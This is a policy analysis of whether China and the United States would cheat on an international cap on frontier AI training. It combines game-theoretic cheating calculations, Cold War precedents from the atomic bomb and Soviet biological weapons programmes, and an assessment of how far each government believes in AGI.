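Secrecy reduces the value of some uses much more than others. A company cannot openly sell a model that its government is hiding, and factories could hardly adopt one without many people finding out. An intelligence agency already works in secret, so it loses little by hiding a model it uses for hacking. Hacking is therefore a stronger motive for cheating than industrial use, although lost economic growth may be a stronger reason to refuse the agreement or withdraw from it openly.

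### The height of the cap

The practical uses of a model above the cap can make a sceptical state as hard to deter as one that believes in AGI. In the basic cheating calculation, AGI was worth 100, a secret programme cost 1 and the penalty for getting caught was 10. A state that gave AGI a 1% chance would comply even if it had no chance of being caught. If such a model is also worth 4 to that state for other purposes, and the state loses this benefit if caught, deterring it takes a 27% chance of detection. That is the same as for a state that gives AGI a 5% chance and has no other motive. If the model is worth 49 for other purposes, the required chance is 82%, the same as for a state that gives AGI a 50% chance and has no other motive.

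A state that crosses the limit gains only the improvement over permitted models. If a hacking capability is worth 10 and permitted models already provide 9 of that, crossing the limit adds 1, and an 8% chance of detection is enough to deter the state. If permitted models provide only 2, the state must expect a 42% chance of detection to be deterred. A sceptic therefore has little to gain by crossing a cap set far above current applications, but a good deal to gain if the cap is close to or below them.

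The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps training below the level of models that already exist. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the cap fourfold in January 2025, and the leading models of 2026 are almost certainly well above it. The draft lets people keep using existing models, so the United States could keep Mythos while China could not train an equivalent. Estimates collected by Geopolitechs put Chinese models about seven or eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026. China would be giving up a capability that it could expect to have within a year and that the United States already had.

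According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers already think Washington tries to stop others from obtaining a strategic technology once it has it. They would see a freeze now as another example. Scher and colleagues also intend the agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. A government that doubts the danger would see no good reason for the restriction and no clear end to it.

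The reward for crossing a fixed cap may shrink over time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that now requires ten times the permitted amount would fit under the cap in about two years, so a patient government could wait rather than cheat. But the draft restricts research into more efficient training to keep dangerous systems out of reach, which would also delay useful ones.

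Raising the cap would reduce the sceptic's motive to cheat, but it would also allow more dangerous models. A convinced state would find this hard to accept because it wants a wide margin below the unknown level at which AI becomes uncontrollable. The two sides could so disagree about the cap for the same reason they disagree about AGI, and a compromise that satisfied the convinced state might leave the sceptic with a strong reason to cheat.

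### Cheating because the rival might

A government with no wish to break the limit may do so because it thinks its rival already has. Abraham and colleagues find that, in every version of their game, a country wants to accelerate if it believes that its rival will. The danger of hurried development no longer deters it, because the rival's acceleration has already created that danger. A sceptic's decision then depends mainly on whether *D* is greater than *E*, meaning whether it is better to have advanced models when the rival has them too. Zhou makes this case for cyber weapons, which he says "cannot be held solely in the hands of others".

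Suppose a sceptic's interim returns are *C* = 10, *F* = 9, *D* = 6 and *E* = 2. If it trusts its rival, it complies, because cheating alone would lower its return from 10 to 9. But if its rival cheats, secret models of its own would raise its return from 2 to 6. Leaving penalties aside, the sceptic does better by cheating if it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is above 20%. Inspections in the convinced state would lower that estimate, while inspections on the sceptic's own territory would not, so the best remedy for defensive cheating by one side may be closer checks on the other.

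Root (2026) reaches a similarly bleak result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models the United States and China. Economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. In a later version, the accumulating risks of misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. A government that dismissed those risks would lack that reason to cooperate.

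Both sides already have suspicions that could strengthen such fears. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. InternetUA quotes Trump as wary of restrictions that might leave the United States second to China. Geopolitechs describes widespread doubt in China that Congress or a later administration would honour an American promise. These statements show that each government expects the other to compete, but not that either would cheat on a limit with working inspections, which neither has ever had to consider.

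The sceptic in Gan's game that would not restart development even after catching its rival cheating might do so for defensive reasons. If the rival's secret models could shut down the sceptic's power grid, the sceptic would have a reason to respond. That makes its threat to restart more credible, but it also makes the sceptic more likely to start a secret programme in response to a false alarm.

### Violations that leaders did not order

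Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide what their firms do, but a laboratory might train a model above the cap without its government's approval. The rival would face the same danger as if the government had ordered the run, and would struggle to tell whether it had.

Some Chinese laboratories have ambitions that do not depend on Beijing's view of AGI. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk openly about building it, though this may not reflect the leadership's view. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates part of a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, about living alongside superhuman AI. Liu expected AI to match his own specialist programming within a year and mourned the loss. But since other companies would develop their models anyway, he felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also distrusted Anthropic and OpenAI and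 wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone. One employee's post does not establish a company's plans, but people with these motives might resent a cap that left American firms with the best existing models.

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, depends heavily on domestic enforcement. It proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI, with licences for models above a certain size. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" could stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies.

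Regulators in China rarely have that independence. The two main bodies responsible for AI, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology, tend to enforce rules in campaigns that follow state and Party priorities. Under pressure, a regulator might first overlook an under-reported training run and later a much larger violation.

Local governments also make limits harder to enforce, because their officials benefit from growth, investment and prestige in their own regions. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. A province might protect an AI company or a data centre in the same way. Anhui has backed the AI company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built up cloud computing centres.

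Companies could also evade the rules without official help. Laboratories might buy chips on the grey market, or train several models that each stay below the licensing threshold and then combine them. The combined model might be much weaker than one trained in a single large run. Still, a regulator that relied on company paperwork could miss even a serious violation. Internal oversight does not always prevent misconduct either. The Chinese retailer Pinduoduo, for example, released apps that exploited weaknesses in Android to collect user data and interfere with rival apps, and its internal oversight bodies were too weak to stop it.

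The false pollution reports declined only after Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. This suggests that China's central government can control local violations when it cares enough. But clean air was a priority for Beijing, and a government that thinks AGI is hype may see little reason to spend money and political capital on policing its own laboratories. Its indifference would make a state programme less likely but a private one more likely.

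Several small risks can also add up. If 20 laboratories each had an independent 3% chance of exceeding the cap in a given year, the chance of at least one violation that year would be 46%. But larger runs are harder for a laboratory to hide from its own government. A company with local protection might conceal the 800 or so chips needed to reach the draft treaty's ceiling in a month, but few could hide enough for a run a hundred times larger without help from the state.

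The United States has similar problems. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude, but TechSpot reports that the NSA, which is part of the same department, was using Anthropic's Mythos despite the blacklist. An agency may keep using a model it finds useful enough even while its department tries to cut ties with the supplier. A sceptical US president could not assume that every agency and company would obey a frontier limit either.

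### How far permitted uses could meet these motives

A frontier limit could allow some of the activities that might otherwise tempt a state to cheat. Science and industry are the easiest to accommodate, since companies and researchers could keep using existing models and train new ones below the cap. A treaty could also give the sceptical state access to a rival's more capable models. Defenders who need a model like Mythos to find flaws in their software do not have to train it themselves. Trump's executive order is already meant to make such tools available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in the United States, and Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

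Such access would answer the officials in Beijing who asked why China could not use Mythos for ordinary purposes. But China would depend on a supplier that could cut it off. Even parts of the NSA, an American spy agency, lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*), so Beijing would have reason to doubt a promise of permanent access. It might also worry that scanning its systems with a rival's model would reveal their weaknesses to that rival.

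Offensive uses are harder to permit, because the convinced state would have to help its rival attack it. The two governments could instead agree not to use frontier models against each other's civilian infrastructure. Geopolitechs suggests Washington may eventually seek a rule like this. But each side would have to verify how the other's spies use their software, which is probably harder than counting chips.

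Even a partial solution could make cheating easier to deter. If a hacking capability above the cap were worth 10 to the state that gives AGI a 1% chance, deterring that state from cheating would require a 48% chance of detection. Shared access that reliably supplied half of that value would lower the required chance to 31%.

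## Whether outsiders can tell how much a state values a technology

A sceptical state needs less checking only if it really wants little from AGI and from the models that a frontier limit forbids. Its rival has to judge this from outside. A state that secretly believes in AGI can easily make the same statements as a sincere sceptic, so the rival needs evidence that a sincere sceptic is much more likely to produce than a secret believer.

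Suppose the rival sees a 20% chance that a professed sceptic is a hidden believer. It then sees that state do something that 90% of sincere sceptics would do, but only 60% of hidden believers. The odds that the state is a hidden believer were 1 to 4. Dividing them by 90/60, or 1.5, makes them 1 to 6, so the chance falls from 20% to 14%. In the earlier example, strict inspection was worthwhile unless this chance was below about 7%. To get from 20% to 7%, the rival needs to see behaviour that is 3.25 times as likely from a sincere sceptic as from a hidden believer.

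Cold War records and testimony make it possible to compare what governments said about two weapons with what they were doing at the time.

### Stalin, Mao and the atomic bomb

On 24 September 1946, Soviet newspapers printed Joseph Stalin's answers to questions from Alexander Werth, a correspondent for the *Sunday Times*. Stalin said that atom bombs were "designed to frighten the weak-nerved" and could not decide a war, according to the translation for Washington in *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Durbrow) to the Secretary of State* (Durbrow, 1946). In an October interview, he truthfully denied having a bomb, referred to his answer to Werth and called for strict international control of atomic energy (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1946).

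By then, the bomb had been the Soviet Union's highest priority for a year. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway dates the change to 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when Stalin turned a small research project into a crash programme. *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (Kurchatov, 1946) records Stalin's private instructions to Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, the following January. The work should proceed "on a Russian scale", and there was no need to look for the cheapest methods. By Holloway's estimate, the project employed at most about 1,000 people in early 1945. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. The first test took place in August 1949.

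Holloway thinks Stalin had two aims: to build a bomb as quickly as possible, and to deny the United States any diplomatic advantage from being the only country with one. Belittling the bomb served the second aim without slowing the first. Stalin was not trying to avoid inspectors. Any country that is behind in a technology has a reason to play it down, and China is behind the United States in frontier AI. Chinese leaders who secretly believed in AGI might therefore talk like sceptics even if nobody had offered them lighter checks.

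In August 1946, Mao Zedong similarly told the American journalist Anna Louise Strong that the atom bomb was "a paper tiger" and that people, not one or two new weapons, decided the outcome of wars. At the time, Mao was fighting a civil war and had no means of building a bomb. But Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, report that after these remarks the head of the Communist Party's secret service began recruiting overseas Chinese scientists, especially specialists in rocketry and nuclear energy.

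On 15 January 1955, Mao and other party leaders approved a nuclear weapons programme at a secret meeting. Thirteen days later, Mao told Finland's first ambassador to China that the United States could not annihilate the Chinese nation with its "small stack of atom bombs", in remarks quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2014). China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. Even then, the government said it still considered the atom bomb a paper tiger, according to UPI's *Mao's theory on atomic bomb* (1964). An observer with only these statements could not have told whether China had no programme, a secret programme or a finished bomb.

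Mao may have meant it when he said that the atom bomb would not decide wars, but he still badly wanted one. A history from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes him as saying "We need the atom bomb", because China had to have one if it did not want others to intimidate it. Similarly, a government may sincerely deny that AGI would transform the world and still want it if a rival might have it.

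Outsiders had better evidence than slogans of how much China valued the bomb. In October 1954, Mao told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he was interested in nuclear weapons, and told India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that China had just begun research on the bomb. American officials knew enough about the programme before the 1964 test to consider attacking it. The National Security Archive describes an April 1964 State Department study which argued that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack.

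Research equipment revealed less about a state's intentions than a weapons site did. In 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to supply China with a research reactor and a cyclotron, a machine for experiments in nuclear physics, for peaceful research. Shen and Xia conclude that Mao intended from the start to build a weapons programme on Soviet help. A data centre built for permitted AI work is similarly ambiguous, because a state could also intend to use it for prohibited work.

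American experts also misjudged what the Soviet Union could do. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. The next year, the Soviet Union found large deposits in its occupation zone in Germany. AI chips are much harder to replace than ore, but a government that thinks its rival cannot get the materials may pay too little attention to whether the rival wants them.

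These cases show that professed indifference to a weapon can mislead outsiders, but not how often it does. Historians remember what Stalin and Mao said because their countries both built the bomb. They have much less to write about when a government belittled a weapon and never sought it.

### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspections

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next three years. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it proposed a treaty on biological and toxin weapons alone. The two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

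The American government did not ask for inspections. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, gave two reasons in a 1971 document, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. Inspections would work only if they were extremely intrusive for both countries, and biological weapons had "questionable utility". All the American agencies involved therefore accepted a procedure for complaints to the United Nations as adequate. Kissinger also saw an advantage in binding other countries to a policy that the United States had already adopted on its own.

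After the biological treaty was signed, the State Department proposed a general rule for chemical weapons. In *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of State (Rush) to the President’s Assistant*, Rush wrote that verification should depend on "the utility of the weapons involved" and on how far a violation would endanger American security. He called the measures in the biological treaty "minimal".

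Washington decided how closely to watch Moscow based on its own low opinion of biological weapons, rather than on how much Moscow valued them. Its reasoning was close to the argument for checking a sceptical state lightly, but that argument depends on the opinion of the state being checked.

Soviet leaders were reaching the opposite conclusion. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, attributes much of this to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. Soviet biology lagged far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering. In 1970 or early 1971, he reportedly sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum that presented the new biology as vital to defence. He modelled it on a physicist's earlier appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. He probably also warned that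 the US military would use genetic engineering to create deadlier pathogens.

Former colleagues remembered Ovchinnikov saying that the party would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is unsure whether the remark is genuine. Several scientists thought Ovchinnikov had little personal interest in weapons and used them to gain political power and research money.

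Ovchinnikov's ally in the armed forces was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing biological weapons programme. Some officials in the defence ministry thought the programme was ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal. To win them over, Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had only moved their own programme into companies and universities. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, took little interest in military questions and left them largely to the ministry. An American spy who met only the doubters would have reported, correctly, that some Soviet officials thought as little of these weapons as Washington did.

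In 1971 a top-secret Soviet edict prioritised military biotechnology and created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. A 1974 edict promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. An outsider who noticed the new institutes could easily have taken them for part of this civilian effort.

Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, estimates that the programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight reserve plants could together have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. A list from CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, is longer, with five main institutes and 40 other facilities under Biopreparat alone. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes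 a highly ambitious attempt to combine bacteria and viruses so that an antibiotic that killed the bacteria would release the virus.

Western governments learned the truth about the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described it to British and American officials. In March 1990 the two governments privately asked Moscow to end the programme, and they pressed Moscow again as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it publicly in 1992, under American pressure.

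Pasechnik defected about 18 years after the decision to expand the programme. If a source like that appeared once every 18 years on average, the chance of getting one within a 12-month response window would be about 5%. A single case is a poor basis for a rate, but that estimate is far below the 27% chance of detection needed in the basic cheating calculation to deter even a state that gives AGI a 5% chance. A frontier limit therefore could not rely mainly on defectors.

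The secret was well kept inside the Soviet system too. Zilinskas describes a two-volume study of Soviet strategic planning, based on interviews with former senior officers and analysts between 1990 and 1993. The words "biology" and "biological" never appear in it. Most of the interviewees had probably never known about the programme. If a government's own planners do not know of a secret project, a foreign expert with good contacts among them will not hear of it from them.

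### When a sincere renunciation fails to convince

The Soviet Union also had difficulty telling how much the United States valued biological weapons. Washington had declared that it was giving them up and had let journalists watch the destruction of its stocks. In August 1972, a Soviet delegation visited former weapons facilities that were becoming cancer research laboratories. Its leader, the health minister Boris Petrovsky, complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons.

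Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence would have had access to raw reports showing that the American programme was over, but may not have shared them with the people who made or carried out decisions. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for their projects. Good evidence that a rival is sincere is of little use if the officials who hold it benefit from making the rival seem dangerous.

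The United States also made its true renunciation of biological weapons look false. The FBI and the US Army had been using a double agent to mislead Soviet intelligence about American weapons research, and after Nixon's announcement they sent the false message that a secret biological programme was continuing. The White House found out in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that it had not affected the Soviet decision to break the treaty.

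The American case supports the low-temptation argument. The United States saw little military use in biological weapons and ended its offensive programme without inspectors forcing it to. Soviet intelligence never found a secret American programme between 1971 and 1992. But the United States also had other reasons to comply, including a nuclear arsenal that made biological weapons less necessary.

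But the same low opinion helped persuade Washington to accept a treaty that left it unable to verify whether a rival with a different view was complying. A state that doubts AGI could repeat this mistake. It might comply with a limit on frontier AI but agree to weak verification for both sides, because it assumes nobody would take great risks for a technology it considers overrated.

It is less certain that inspections would have stopped the Soviet programme. Kissinger's point about intrusiveness was serious, since vaccine laboratories can look much like weapons laboratories. (Leitenberg writes that the final treaty dropped on-site verification from the original British draft, but according to Kissinger's memorandum, that draft had none.) In September 1992, Russia agreed to open its military biological facilities to visitors, but its negotiators stalled for years and the talks ended in 1996.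 When Leitenberg testified in 2014, outsiders still could not enter the three main military laboratories.

### What Chinese plans and speeches reveal

Outsiders have no opened archives on China's present leaders, so they rely heavily on published documents. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, finds little about AGI in them. The 2017 national AI plan mentions it once, in passing, in a line about research on mathematical models. The more recent AI+ initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the economy, does not refer to AGI directly. At a Politburo study session in 2025, Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" that would lead a new industrial transformation, but did not mention AGI.

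The 2017 plan predates today's language models, so it is poor evidence of what anyone in Beijing thinks now. AI+ is recent, and a sincere sceptic would want a policy like it, but so would a hidden believer, because wider use of AI brings growth, and revenue for the companies that train models, whether or not AGI follows. Neither would announce a secret project in a public plan. The Soviet edicts of 1971 and 1974 illustrate the problem, since a reader who had only the civilian one would have seen a government interested in medicine and farming. China's five-year plans for the whole economy can likewise show how much the government wants AI in factories and hospitals, but not whether it also wants something it would rather hide.

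Xi's published remarks resemble Stalin's answers to Werth more than Kurchatov's private notes. A record of what Chinese leaders say in private would be much better evidence, though a rival might not believe it. In October 1941, a Soviet spy obtained a British report that found an atomic bomb feasible. Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap because the spy's information seemed too good. According to Holloway, the Soviet government did nothing with the report partly because of this suspicion and partly because the German army was advancing on Moscow.

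The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, adds another difficulty because it can also mean general-purpose AI. It appeared in the official summary of a Politburo meeting in 2023. A later article in the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, contrasted it with specialised AI that can do only one task. Chan takes this as a sign that the leaders meant something more ordinary than AGI as Americans understand it. That reading is reasonable, but the article also equated the term with "strong AI" and described systems that generalise and draw inferences in a human-like way, so a reader who expected to find belief in AGI could find evidence of it there too.

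Chan argues that if Beijing were hiding an interest in AGI, it would probably discourage people from talking about it. Instead, local governments use the term in policy documents, and Chinese company leaders talk about AGI freely. Beijing and Chongqing have state-run institutes with the term in their names, and a state university in Hefei has opened an AGI research centre. This openness is some evidence against concealment. Part of the Chinese state is also already paying for AGI research, including work on brain-inspired methods at the Beijing institute, which is evidence against complete indifference.

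Chinese leaders have also talked more about the dangers of AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Xi devoted one of the four main parts of a speech at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 to safety and called for keeping AI under human control. A government that privately expected AGI would have good reason to say this, but so would one worried about hackers, terrorists and unreliable software. Xi's warnings about abuse and malicious use fit that concern well.

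China's support for safety institutions is similarly ambiguous. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) uses dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents to study a network of experts that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. Some members seem genuinely worried about catastrophe. Singer and colleagues think the government's immediate priority is growth, and that it probably backs the network mainly to take part in global discussions. The experts' fears are therefore weak evidence of what China's leaders believe.

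### What Beijing does with chips, money and models

What a state does can reveal more than what it says, because acting requires it to give something up. Chan names three things that Beijing would probably do differently if it were racing to AGI.

If Beijing believed AGI was close, it would have moved faster to let companies import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible. In early 2026 it was instead trying to balance imports against support for China's own chipmakers. This is the strongest of Chan's indicators, because turning away computing power would be a large sacrifice for a government that expected AGI within two or three years. It would be a smaller one for a government that expected AGI in ten years and feared that Washington would cut off the supply before then, so the evidence counts mainly against a belief that AGI is close. Low imports are also harder to interpret now that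 the United States has tightened its restrictions, because they may reflect American policy more than Chinese preferences.

Chan would also expect a government racing to build AGI to bring the country's computing power under central control. China is building a national computing network, but this is a long-term effort to make better use of scattered data centres, and Chan sees no sign that the state is taking over those of Alibaba or Tencent. However, a government that secretly believed in AGI might also leave those data centres alone, because the companies already know how to train large models and a takeover would alarm the rest of the world. The US government has not seized its companies' data centres either, though many people in Washington talk about a race.

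Beijing also encourages companies to publish their models for anyone to download. If it expected the first AGI to give its owner lasting dominance, it would be giving away part of its advantage. But a government that believed this and was in second place might accept the loss for a time, because open models win users abroad and weaken the leader's business. Outsiders can measure what the published models can do, but they can't use them to learn about a model that a company or an agency has kept to itself.

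Suppose a sincere sceptic is 1.5 times as likely as a hidden believer to show each of these behaviours. If the behaviours were independent, all three together would reduce a 20% suspicion to just under 7%, barely enough to make light inspection the better choice in the earlier example. But they are probably not independent, because a single policy of building up Chinese industry could explain the support for domestic chipmakers, the private data centres and the open models. If so, all three may provide little more evidence than one, and the suspicion would fall only to about 14%.

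Spending suggests the same conclusion as Chan's indicators. The leading Chinese laboratories have had far less money than their American rivals, and Beijing has not made up the difference. A government that doubted AGI would not want to, but one that believed in it might also hold back if it could not use the money well while chips were scarce.

These indicators would reveal an all-out national race like the Soviet bomb project, with its 600,000 people, but cheating on a frontier limit could be much smaller. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, the 800 or so chips needed to reach their draft treaty's ceiling in a month would cost about $25 million. Even 80,000 chips, enough for a run a hundred times larger, would cost about $2.5 billion. A large state could find that sum without changing its chip policy, centralising its data centres or closing its companies' models. Chan makes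 a good case that Beijing was not in an all-out race in early 2026, but this is much weaker evidence against a secret project under a treaty.

### Company founders and the state

Some of China's most prominent technology executives clearly want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." In autumn 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the industry regarded AGI as a certainty, and predicted that AI would then surpass human intelligence and improve itself. Wu used the same Chinese term that is ambiguous in official documents, but he defined it as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities.

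The founders' ambitions are not good evidence of what Beijing believes, because even a sceptical government would have little reason to discourage them. Their companies produce useful models and attract investment whether or not AGI arrives. A government that secretly believed in AGI would also welcome their work. Wu, moreover, runs a company that sells cloud computing, so predictions of very powerful AI are good for business.

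Access to leaders is slightly more informative. Singer and colleagues note that Premier Li Qiang and Xi met Liang in the weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and that Chinese leaders then pushed AI development with "unmistakable urgency". The founder of another AI company, MiniMax, met Li in early 2026. The leaders must have had some chance to hear the case for AGI, and Ovchinnikov's career shows what a persuasive scientist with access can achieve. But leaders who wanted growth and technological independence would also invite the people who had just embarrassed their American competitors.

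The newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic over whether China is "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is near and will change everything. It judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. There was no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, no central project and no large transfer of resources to one. The believer's best argument was that DeepSeek's success had brought new attention and money. ChinaTalk also objected to the question, because founders, investors and officials in China want different things. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reached a similar view of Beijing's priorities.

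On the public evidence, the sceptics in that debate are more convincing about what Beijing is doing than about why. Chan suggests that people in China do not expect the winner of a race to AGI to take everything. Yao Shunyu, a leading AI scientist at Tencent, has argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy and sometimes improve on a technical approach once someone has shown that it works. A government that agreed could let American companies pay for the expensive experiments and still expect to have AGI soon after them. This would look like indifference to AGI, but the plan works only if someone else goes first. If a frontier limit stopped the Americans, the same government would have to choose between going without AGI and building it first. Its behaviour in an open race is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour under a limit.

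### The same test for Washington

American officials sound more convinced about AGI, but their statements need the same scrutiny. Chan describes a "race to the bomb" logic in Washington, in which China would upset the balance of power if it reached AGI first. This reasoning later became an important justification for restricting AI chip exports. Treasury Secretary Bessent seemed to express the same belief when he warned that nothing else would matter if China won the AI race.

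A government that doubted AGI might say and do much of this anyway. Chip restrictions also hold back ordinary military and commercial uses of AI. Officials who want sanctions, or money for their programmes, gain from making the stakes sound enormous, as Soviet intelligence did when it exaggerated American weapons. Observers also have to consider that Chinese leaders may be hiding a belief in AGI and that some American leaders may be professing more belief than they have.

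American policy has also given mixed evidence of how much Washington values AGI. Chan's account of Beijing's dilemma over the H200 implies that Washington was willing to let at least some of these chips go to China. A government that was sure AGI would be decisive would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to build it, unless it thought that keeping China dependent on American chips mattered more. According to Xiao, Trump's June executive order and a presidential memorandum issued the same month focused mainly on cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, military applications and malicious use, all of which would worry a government even if it had never considered AGI. Singer and colleagues observed in 2025 that the administration emphasised the opportunities of AI over its safety.

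Translation can also mislead readers in Beijing. A Chinese official who took the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" literally would make much the same mistake as an American who took every official use of 通用人工智能 to mean AGI.

A Chinese analyst who applied Chan's indicators to the United States would get a confusing answer. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, as companies in a country racing to AGI would, but they have commercial reasons to do so. The government has not centralised computing power, and its chip policy has alternated between sales and restrictions. The analyst could see that American companies were spending huge sums to reach AGI, but would still be unsure whether the president expected them to succeed.

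Chan warns that Americans tend to project their own attitudes onto Beijing and assume that China must be racing because the United States is. If either government were sceptical of AGI, it could likewise fail to check whether its rival shared its doubts, as Washington did in 1971. A convinced government could mistake its rival's real doubts for deception, as Soviet officials did after Nixon's announcement.

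## What happens to compliance when the sceptical state changes its mind

A correct judgement that a rival doubts AGI can become outdated while the agreement is in force. Cheating becomes more tempting if the sceptical state comes to think AGI is more valuable, but can become less tempting if it comes to think AGI is more dangerous, and the same news can lead it to both conclusions.

### A bigger prize and a bigger danger

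In Gan's game, a state that values strategic control (*Z*) at 2 complies without any monitoring. If that value rises to 4, a secret breakout is worth 3.2 to the state and the pause only 2.5. The other side then needs a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time.

Now suppose the state keeps *Z* at 4 but raises its estimate of the chance that advancing alone would end in catastrophe from 20% to 50%. A breakout is then worth only 1.7, and the state would comply even if nobody were watching. (The game requires a race to be at least as dangerous as a lone advance, so the state must also raise its estimate for a race from 40% to at least 50%.) This calculation and all those below that change Gan's inputs are this reference's own.

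The larger the prize, the more risk a state must see in advancing alone before it stops wanting a breakout. The threshold is 29% at *Z* = 3, 34% at *Z* = 4 and 43% at *Z* = 8. Above 55%, no prize is large enough to make a breakout attractive, because the state already expects 45% of the prize from the pause (half of control, with a 90% chance of surviving to enjoy it). A lone advance with less than a 45% chance of survival cannot be worth more than that.

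Fear of a race has a weaker effect. If a state at *Z* = 4 still puts the risk of a lone advance at 20% but now puts the risk of a race at 50%, an undetected breakout is as attractive as before. Getting caught is worse for the state, so the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 32% to 28%. The state would also pay for up to 0.0667 findings a month, up from 0.0556. But if it puts the risk of a race above 53%, it would rather wait than restart development after catching its rival cheating, so the rival could cheat without consequences.

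A rise in the sceptic's valuation makes the sceptic harder to deter, but it also helps the agreement by making a convinced rival easier to deter. Once its *Z* passes 2.67, the former sceptic would respond to the rival's breakout and would pay for more monitoring.

### What could change a government's mind

Chinese sources from 2026 show signs of both changes. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) calls the arrival of Claude Mythos in April a "startling breakthrough moment" that might intensify geopolitical competition. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research institute. In March, China's 15th Five-Year Plan called for exploring pathways to AGI. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that the plan lists this separately from general-purpose large models, so it is harder to argue that the Chinese term means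 only general-purpose AI. Qian still describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", because the plan's executive summary leaves AGI out and near-term economic goals come first.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* traces China's official interest in AGI to the 2017 national AI plan, citing the same line that Chan dismissed as a passing remark about mathematical models. Specialists can disagree by nine years about when a government took up AGI, so the terms of a treaty cannot depend on them agreeing that a government has changed its mind.

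Laboratories may also do much of the work towards AGI before their government believes in it, which would give the government something to build on if it changed its mind. Qian cites a state-backed institute in Shanghai whose system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and the company MiniMax, which said in February that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither used the term "recursive self-improvement", although the institute called its system a "self-evolving closed loop".

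The sceptical state might also want a different kind of AGI. Many of the Chinese scientists Qian quotes expect AGI to need robots that learn from the physical world, and to take longer than American companies predict. A government that adopted this view would value AGI more but might have less use for a secret training run, so its change of mind would be less of a threat to a cap on computing power.

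The perceived danger is rising too. On 16 November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the article did not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. It also suggests that Chinese companies now expect AGI but not the far more powerful systems that might follow.

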